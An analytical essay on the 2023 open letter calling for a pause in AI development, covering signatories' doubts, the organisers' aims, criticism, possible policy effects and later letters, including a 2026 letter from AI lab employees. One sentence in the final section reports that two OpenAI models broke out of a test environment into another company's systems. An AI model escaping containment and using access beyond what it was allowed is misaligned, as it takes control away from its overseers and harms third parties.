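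Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, signed the letter and withdrew his name a day later. The MIT study probably includes nobody who withdrew, because the students wrote to people listed as signatories. All the doubts they recorded came from signatories who were not doubtful enough to withdraw.

Stone's and Bengio's views both match what Struckman and Kupiec report about expectations, and Stone's also match what they report about extinction. But the views of two prominent people don't show how common those attitudes were. Journalists also have a reason to quote signatories who disagree with the letter, because disagreement makes a better story.

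### What the organisers hoped for

Statements from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) seem to conflict. In its FAQs of 31 March 2023, FLI wrote that its "central hope" was for the companies racing each other to pause and work out how to proceed more safely. In September, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his "key goal" was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He thought many had kept their anxiety to themselves for fear of looking like Luddites.

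The two statements are mostly compatible, because people can hope for things they don't expect. FLI stated its central hope when answering the question "What do you expect in 6 months?", so it could have predicted a pause there but didn't. The FAQs also mention a second purpose, to "channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months. Tegmark ruled out only an *immediate* pause, and later in the same interview he said that safety standards would eventually force one.

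The statements are harder to reconcile on which goal mattered most. In March, FLI emphasised the companies' pause, while in September Tegmark emphasised the public conversation. By then the conversation had taken off and the pause had not happened, so he had some reason to remember the conversation as the main goal. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described a similar shift by Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. He now placed his hopes of "slowing down" AI in a summit planned by the British government, which Axios called "a subtle reframing" of his original goal.

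But Tegmark may have been telling the truth. He would have weakened his demand in March by saying he didn't expect it to be met, so we wouldn't expect him to have said so then.

FLI probably thought a pause was possible. It wrote in the FAQs that the companies would like one but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Benjamin Kuipers was more doubtful, because he didn't think the companies trusted each other enough.

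Perilli guessed that no signatory expected a six-month pause. If Tegmark's account is accurate, this was true of Tegmark himself, the president of FLI, which wrote the letter. In that case, a signatory's low expectations don't show that they disagreed with FLI.

### Signing a text one does not accept

In August 2023, WIRED used the MIT study to argue that the letter had overshadowed the nearer-term concerns of many of its signatories. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who had reviewed the paper before publication, said these signatories had lent their names to extreme views.

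WIRED's argument is about what the public heard. The study can't settle that, because the students asked signatories what they thought and didn't measure news coverage.

Others had made similar complaints about the letter and the debate around it. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West said that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* said that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

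These mechanisms are plausible, but some evidence suggests that nearer-term worries were not drowned out. That September, Axios reported that the worldwide conversation about AI had "intensely focused" on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI. Both this account and WIRED's view were journalists' impressions, not counts of articles.

FLI denied that it was ignoring present harms. In the FAQs, it listed discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration and damage to the environment among the harms that AI systems of any capacity create, and said that working on them was compatible with working on larger risks. This fairly answers the charge that FLI didn't care, but it doesn't show what the public took away from the letter.

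Weiss-Blatt's criticism holds even without news coverage, because the list of signatories shows their names but not their reservations. Moshe Vardi, an eminent computer scientist, gave the letter his authority by signing it, and readers had no way of knowing that he disagreed with almost every line. The criticism applies less to Stone, who identified "very much" with FLI's statement that humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI.

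How extreme the views were is also debatable, since FLI raised the replacement of humanity and the loss of control only as questions. A signatory could think those questions worth asking without expecting catastrophe.

A commenter on an online forum, who had decided not to sign, worried about being held to the letter's literal claims. FLI wanted the labs to find safety protocols that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the labs paused and then announced that they had such protocols, a signatory who objected that none exist would be asked why they had signed a letter saying the labs could find them in six months. People might then stop trusting the signatory to mean what they say in public.

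Another reader pointed out that the letter asked for a pause of *at least* six months, and the commenter accepted the correction. That answers the objection to the deadline, but not the objection that safety beyond a reasonable doubt is impossible, or objections to other claims in the letter.

FLI replied that it had never required full agreement from signatories. It told people who thought that artificial general intelligence was hype, "That's OK." But the signatories' names were attached to the letter, and FLI explained its position in a separate document that many of the letter's readers presumably never saw.

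Bengio answered a different criticism, that he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He wrote that signing a letter about a specific subject doesn't commit anyone to the other signatories' statements. He is right, but signatories are still answerable for the letter itself. They can probably best protect themselves by publishing their reservations, as Stone and Bengio did at the time. Vardi did something similar through the MIT study, weeks later and for a much smaller audience.

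People who take extinction seriously have complained about the letter too. In October 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had declined to sign the letter but had been happy that it existed, and that "this was a mistake". He said opponents had used it for years to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, by claiming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023. Weiss-Blatt had complained that the letter made people with ordinary worries look like believers in catastrophe. Mowshowitz was concerned about the people who did worry about catastrophe, most of whom didn't support the pause but now looked as if they did.

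### What came after the letter

None of the major AI companies heeded the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, as CBS News later noted, and Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. However, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown.

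Six months later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) also cited an executive order in which President Biden told developers to share safety test results with the government. By then, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at the British government's summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre admitted that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up".

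The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent signatory, had been less impressed in September 2023. He saw "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

The order of these events doesn't prove that the letter caused any of them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already impressed and alarmed many people, including the people who wrote the letter. That alarm could have led voters to worry and politicians to hold hearings even without the letter. Some of the work was also under way before the letter. In its FAQs, FLI named the AI Act among the measures it had already supported. In the same week as the letter, a separate group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

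The clearest link, though a small one, is that UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its principles for ethical AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. To credit the letter with the hearings or the executive order, one would want similar evidence, such as officials saying they acted because of it. Polls that asked the same question just before and just after the letter would also help.

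Stone's radio interview helps the organisers' case a little. He named public awareness as the likely effect before it happened, so supporters can't be accused of choosing it in hindsight. But it was a fairly safe prediction, because concern about AI would probably have grown in 2023 anyway.

The letter may well have made a difference. It gave journalists a story and politicians a long list of experts to cite, and Axios credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Nobody has shown how much of the later activity depended on it.

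### Letters that asked for something else

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the leading figures on the list had not signed the pause letter, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

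The extinction statement did not demand a pause, so people who ran AI companies could sign it without promising to stop anything. It also left little room for the kind of partial agreement that the students found. A pause letter signatory who commented on *Statement on AI Extinction* thought that such a simple statement made it easier to build a broad coalition. The disadvantage is that signatories agreed on a priority without saying how likely extinction was or what anyone should do about it.

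The Center for AI Safety lists Phillip Isola, a contributor to the MIT study, among the signatories. The students quote him on competition, weapons and drug discovery. His signature suggests that he was also concerned about extinction, though he may have added it after they spoke.

In October 2025, FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely.

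Employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request on 28 July 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

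The new letter's wording deals with two problems from 2023. FLI had asked for a pause that many signatories didn't expect and some didn't want, while these employees could support preparations even if they thought it too early to slow down. The letter also starts from the competition that Kuipers described. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that no lab can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it did not require either to slow down.

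Seventy of the 1,134 signatories, about 6%, explained themselves in comments published with their names. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

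Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought the letter itself might help labs coordinate. Once people in the US, in China and at the various labs can all see that the others want to slow down, he wrote, "that's when coordination becomes possible". On this view, the signatures matter even if the government does nothing, because each lab can learn from them what people at rival labs want. Peter Reiner had hoped for something similar in 2023, when he said the pause letter gave companies cover for being cautious.

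The comments answer part of Weiss-Blatt's objection, since readers can see some of the reservations alongside the signatures. But most signatories left no comment, and the text does not make clear what they fear. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could well wipe out humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories could mean the end of humanity. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that the phrase was ambiguous "on purpose" and defended the choice because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.
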